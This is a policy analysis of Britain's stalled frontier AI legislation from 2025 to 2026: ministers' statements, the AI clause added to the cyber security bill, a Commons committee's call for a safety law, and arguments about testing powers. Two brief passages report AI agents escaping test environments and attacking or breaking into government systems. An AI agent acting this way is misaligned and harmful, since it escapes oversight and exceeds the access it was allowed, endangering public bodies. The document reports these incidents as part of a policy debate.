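Kyle moved to the business department in September 2025. MPs asked his successor, Liz Kendall, about the AI bill in the Commons on 10 September, days into her job. One MP recalled Kyle's warning that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic, complained that he had "failed to deliver legislation to protect the public", and asked whether Kendall would deliver a bill. According to Hansard, as reproduced by Westminster Brief, she replied cautiously that it was early days, that she was listening to everyone involved, and that "wherever action is required, I will take it".

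New ministers often avoid repeating their predecessors' promises, so the answer means little by itself. But Kyle had said in June that the government would legislate, and Kendall could have repeated that without giving a date.

### Kendall's targeted approach

Kendall was clearer on 3 December 2025, in evidence to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Exactly a year earlier, Kyle had given the same committee his fullest account of the narrow bill. Near the end of the session Chi Onwurah, still the chair, asked for a yes or no on whether an AI bill was coming. Kendall said she was thinking about specific areas where the government might need to act "rather than a big all-encompassing Bill". Onwurah replied, "That sounds like a no" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Secretary of State*, 2025, question 81).

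Taken literally, Kendall's words ruled out only the comprehensive bill. The narrow bill, with its testing duty and new status for AISI, would have fitted her description of a specific area quite well. But the areas she mentioned were growth, regulatory issues and protecting children online. Neither she nor the MPs mentioned AISI or pre-release testing during the session, which ran to 83 numbered questions. She had told Onwurah at the start that her vision and Kyle's were "completely in alignment", so she apparently did not see this as a change of course.

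Chatbots were the AI problem she most wanted to deal with. She had asked officials whether the Online Safety Act, the 2023 law on illegal and harmful online content, covered all of them. They found that it did not, and she told the committee that she would legislate to close the gap if necessary. That would protect children from some products already on the market, but it would not help AISI find out whether an unreleased model could assist with a cyberattack, the kind of danger the narrow bill was meant to detect.

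Kendall had also inherited the copyright dispute on which the comprehensive bill depended. By December, three of the four technical working groups had met, without formal terms of reference. She promised a full response to the consultation by 18 March. In March the government retreated on copyright, and the Financial Times reported that the comprehensive bill would slip to 2027. That report is hard to reconcile with Kendall's statement in December that she was not thinking of a comprehensive bill. Ministers may still have wanted a copyright law, in which case it is unclear how much of the bill's safety content remained.

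The next session of Parliament, in which Kyle had intended to introduce the comprehensive bill, opened in May 2026. Ministers brought back an unfinished cybersecurity bill, but by the autumn they had still not introduced one on frontier AI.

In September 2026, however, The Guardian reported that Keir Starmer's ministers had begun work on compulsory pre-release testing, the central duty in the narrow bill, and that the work had lapsed in his last months as prime minister. If so, at least some of them still favoured a testing duty more than a year after the first delay. The plan may have gone no further because a departing prime minister has little authority for a dispute with American technology companies, but that is a guess.

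### Burnham, Narayan and the end of DSIT

Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer by the summer of 2026, abolished DSIT, the department that had promised the bill. Judging by the departments' new names, science and innovation went to the business department and digital policy went to the culture department. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was given a seat at the cabinet table, but the government's AI announcements that October came from the Cabinet Office and the business and culture departments. Reviving the bill would probably need the agreement of all three.

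Burnham himself was interested in an international agreement. He told the Labour conference that he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to put AI "centre stage", and that a new global code would follow. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described growing pressure on the government to pass a domestic law as well. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned, saying that AI companies were failing to act responsibly, and AI agents had reportedly attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

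Narayan resisted that pressure, telling the same conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

Lawyers quoted by Breese disputed the legal part of this. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains a model on unlicensed work risks being sued by the owner, but it may train on material that it owns or has licensed. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed to Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence of training in Britain.

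The Getty case also points to a larger problem with Narayan's argument. Copyright law may discourage companies from training models in Britain, but they can train them elsewhere and offer them to British customers. The narrow bill was about the safety of such models, which even an actual ban on building them in Britain would not have addressed. Narayan was also now using copyright as a reason not to have a bill, although ministers had given it in 2025 as a reason for a larger one.

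Within a fortnight Narayan sounded more willing to legislate. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary", though he added that the government would not "look to law alone". He compared the present with the Industrial Revolution, when laws to protect children in the mills achieved little until 1833, when Parliament created an inspectorate to enforce them. He concluded that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws.

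The comparison supports his critics' case at least as well as his own. In 2026 Britain had an expert institution in AISI, which employed more than a hundred technical specialists, but it had no frontier AI law for them to enforce. Factory inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's consent, while AISI's researchers still needed companies to agree to give them access.

The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) sets out several measures the government announced on the day of the speech. Officials would plan for major incidents involving AI agents and look at how companies could report near misses. AISI was already testing the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government. Narayan told the companies they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but there was no power to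 make them comply. The only measure that pointed towards a change in the law was a promise to explore stronger protection against AI risks, including loss of control, through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

### The clause in the cyber bill

This was the cybersecurity bill Kyle had asked for in his first days in office. It updates the 2018 regulations that protect computer systems used by essential services such as hospitals and utilities. Kendall introduced it on 12 November 2025, and MPs finished examining it in committee on 3 February 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Ministers then carried it over into the new session. Although Kyle had wanted the bill urgently and it was in the 2024 King's Speech, it took 16 months to reach Parliament.

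On 19 October 2026, a week after Narayan's speech, the government tabled an amendment on AI. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described its powers in these terms:

- The government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.
- It could test their systems, or require the developers to test their own models.
- It could impose sanctions on companies that did not comply.

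These powers would cover a company if it was a critical supplier to an essential service. If an energy company or a data centre used an AI model, for example, both the model and its developer could be covered. Smith, who opposes the clause, thought it gave ministers very broad discretion. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose more mildly, as helping the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The two descriptions are compatible, because a power to investigate incidents may need to be broad. How far the government goes will depend on secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act. It has promised to consult industry on those rules.

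The clause provides for sanctions, and in that respect it is stronger than anything Kyle described. But it is based on the security of essential services rather than the abilities of the model, as the narrow bill was. A company normally becomes a critical supplier through products that its customers already use, so it is uncertain whether ministers could apply the clause to a new model that nobody had yet bought, which is the kind that pre-release testing covers. Some of the dangers that worry AISI, such as help with making biological weapons, also have little to do with a power company's software.

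Ministers also departed from their promise to consult first. They were adding powers over AI developers to a nearly finished bill, with consultation to follow. Smith wrote on 24 October that the bill had reached its last substantive stage for amendments, and that the following Monday's debate was likely to be the only real chance to scrutinise the clause. Her complaint is reasonable even for supporters of the policy, because a later government can more easily misuse or abandon a power that Parliament has barely discussed.

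Some peers wanted to use the same bill to strengthen AISI. A UK Parliament list of Lords amendments refers to a clause from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, on "standards, inspection and enforcement powers" for the institute. Those powers would have made it close to a regulator, which went beyond Kyle's plan.

### The committee's case for a law

On 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the most detailed case for legislation, calling for an AI safety bill and a regulator. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, chairs the committee, and seven of its eleven members belong to the governing party. The committee found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI and listed ten gaps, including the lack of any power to obtain models, verify companies' safety claims independently, make companies report incidents, or halt the release of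 a dangerous model.

The narrow bill would have filled only a few of these gaps. Compulsory testing would have given AISI a legal right to see models, and the results would have provided some independent check on what companies said about them. Kyle never proposed mandatory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, rules on compensation, or controls on models that companies use internally before release. Controls on internal use have become more important as developers have started using their strongest systems for their own work. If the narrow bill had passed on time, by the end of 2026 Parliament would probably have been discussing how to extend an existing law.

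The committee's report, published a month after the government tabled its clause, still described the lack of statutory access to models as a gap. The committee may have thought the clause too limited, or it may have been counting only powers already in force.

The committee's economic argument was almost the opposite of the worry in 2025 that a bill would put AI companies off. It argued that people and businesses will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and that recent incidents, in which AI agents escaped test environments and got into government systems, had damaged that trust. It cited an estimate from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth. The estimate indicates how much is at stake, but it is not evidence that a frontier safety law would create the trust. Someone deciding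 whether to use AI for payroll may care more about its mistakes than about whether AISI tested its ability to help with hacking.

By then nothing had come of the plan to make AISI an independent statutory body, and it still relied on the companies' voluntary cooperation.

### Reynolds and Byrne

Jonathan Reynolds, who by then held the business post Kyle had moved to in 2025, rejected a testing duty on 6 December. He told the BBC that Britain might lose "access to the frontier models" if it took a legal step against the developers. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports his view that having rules but nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the companies and no rules. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear.

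Few supporters of a law had claimed that it was. The narrow bill would have let the government find out about some dangers earlier, which is useful even if the companies are foreign. The week before, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), Blaise Metreweli, had called for testing before release to become the norm, which would not necessarily require a law.

The worry about access is more serious, and there is some evidence for it. Smith cites research by GovAI which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law, so other things must explain its 7%. Even if the EU's law accounts for the whole difference, it affected only about four more releases in every hundred. Most businesses would lose little from that, but the harm could be serious if the missing model were the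 best available tool for finding flaws in hospital software before attackers did.

AISI's early access is a separate matter, because a company could keep selling a model in Britain but show it to the institute later. According to a Guardian report that Constantin cites, officials feared that AISI could lose its early access to American systems if the government created a new regulator. The institute had recently found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours, and the government would want such warnings as soon as possible. Vallance had hinted at the same worry in February 2025, but by December 2026 there were more capable models to test, so ministers had more to lose if the companies stopped cooperating.

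Reynolds's position is hard to reconcile with the clause his government had tabled seven weeks earlier. If a duty to test models might drive American companies away, a power to inspect them, order tests and impose sanctions might do so too. Ministers could reply that a power held in reserve is less provocative than a duty that applies to every new model, and that the power covers only suppliers to essential services. Reynolds's other objection, that no single country could pass such a law, seems to apply to both the duty and the power.

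Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms on which companies sell AI in Britain. His committee had acknowledged that companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. But a country can keep a foreign product off its market without having jurisdiction over the company that made it.

This works best against a company that wants British customers and keeps its model on its own servers. It is much less useful against a Chinese developer that publishes a model for anyone to download, since nothing is sold and nobody can recall the copies. It also depends on how much the American companies value the British market, and Reynolds evidently thinks Britain needs their models more than they need its customers.
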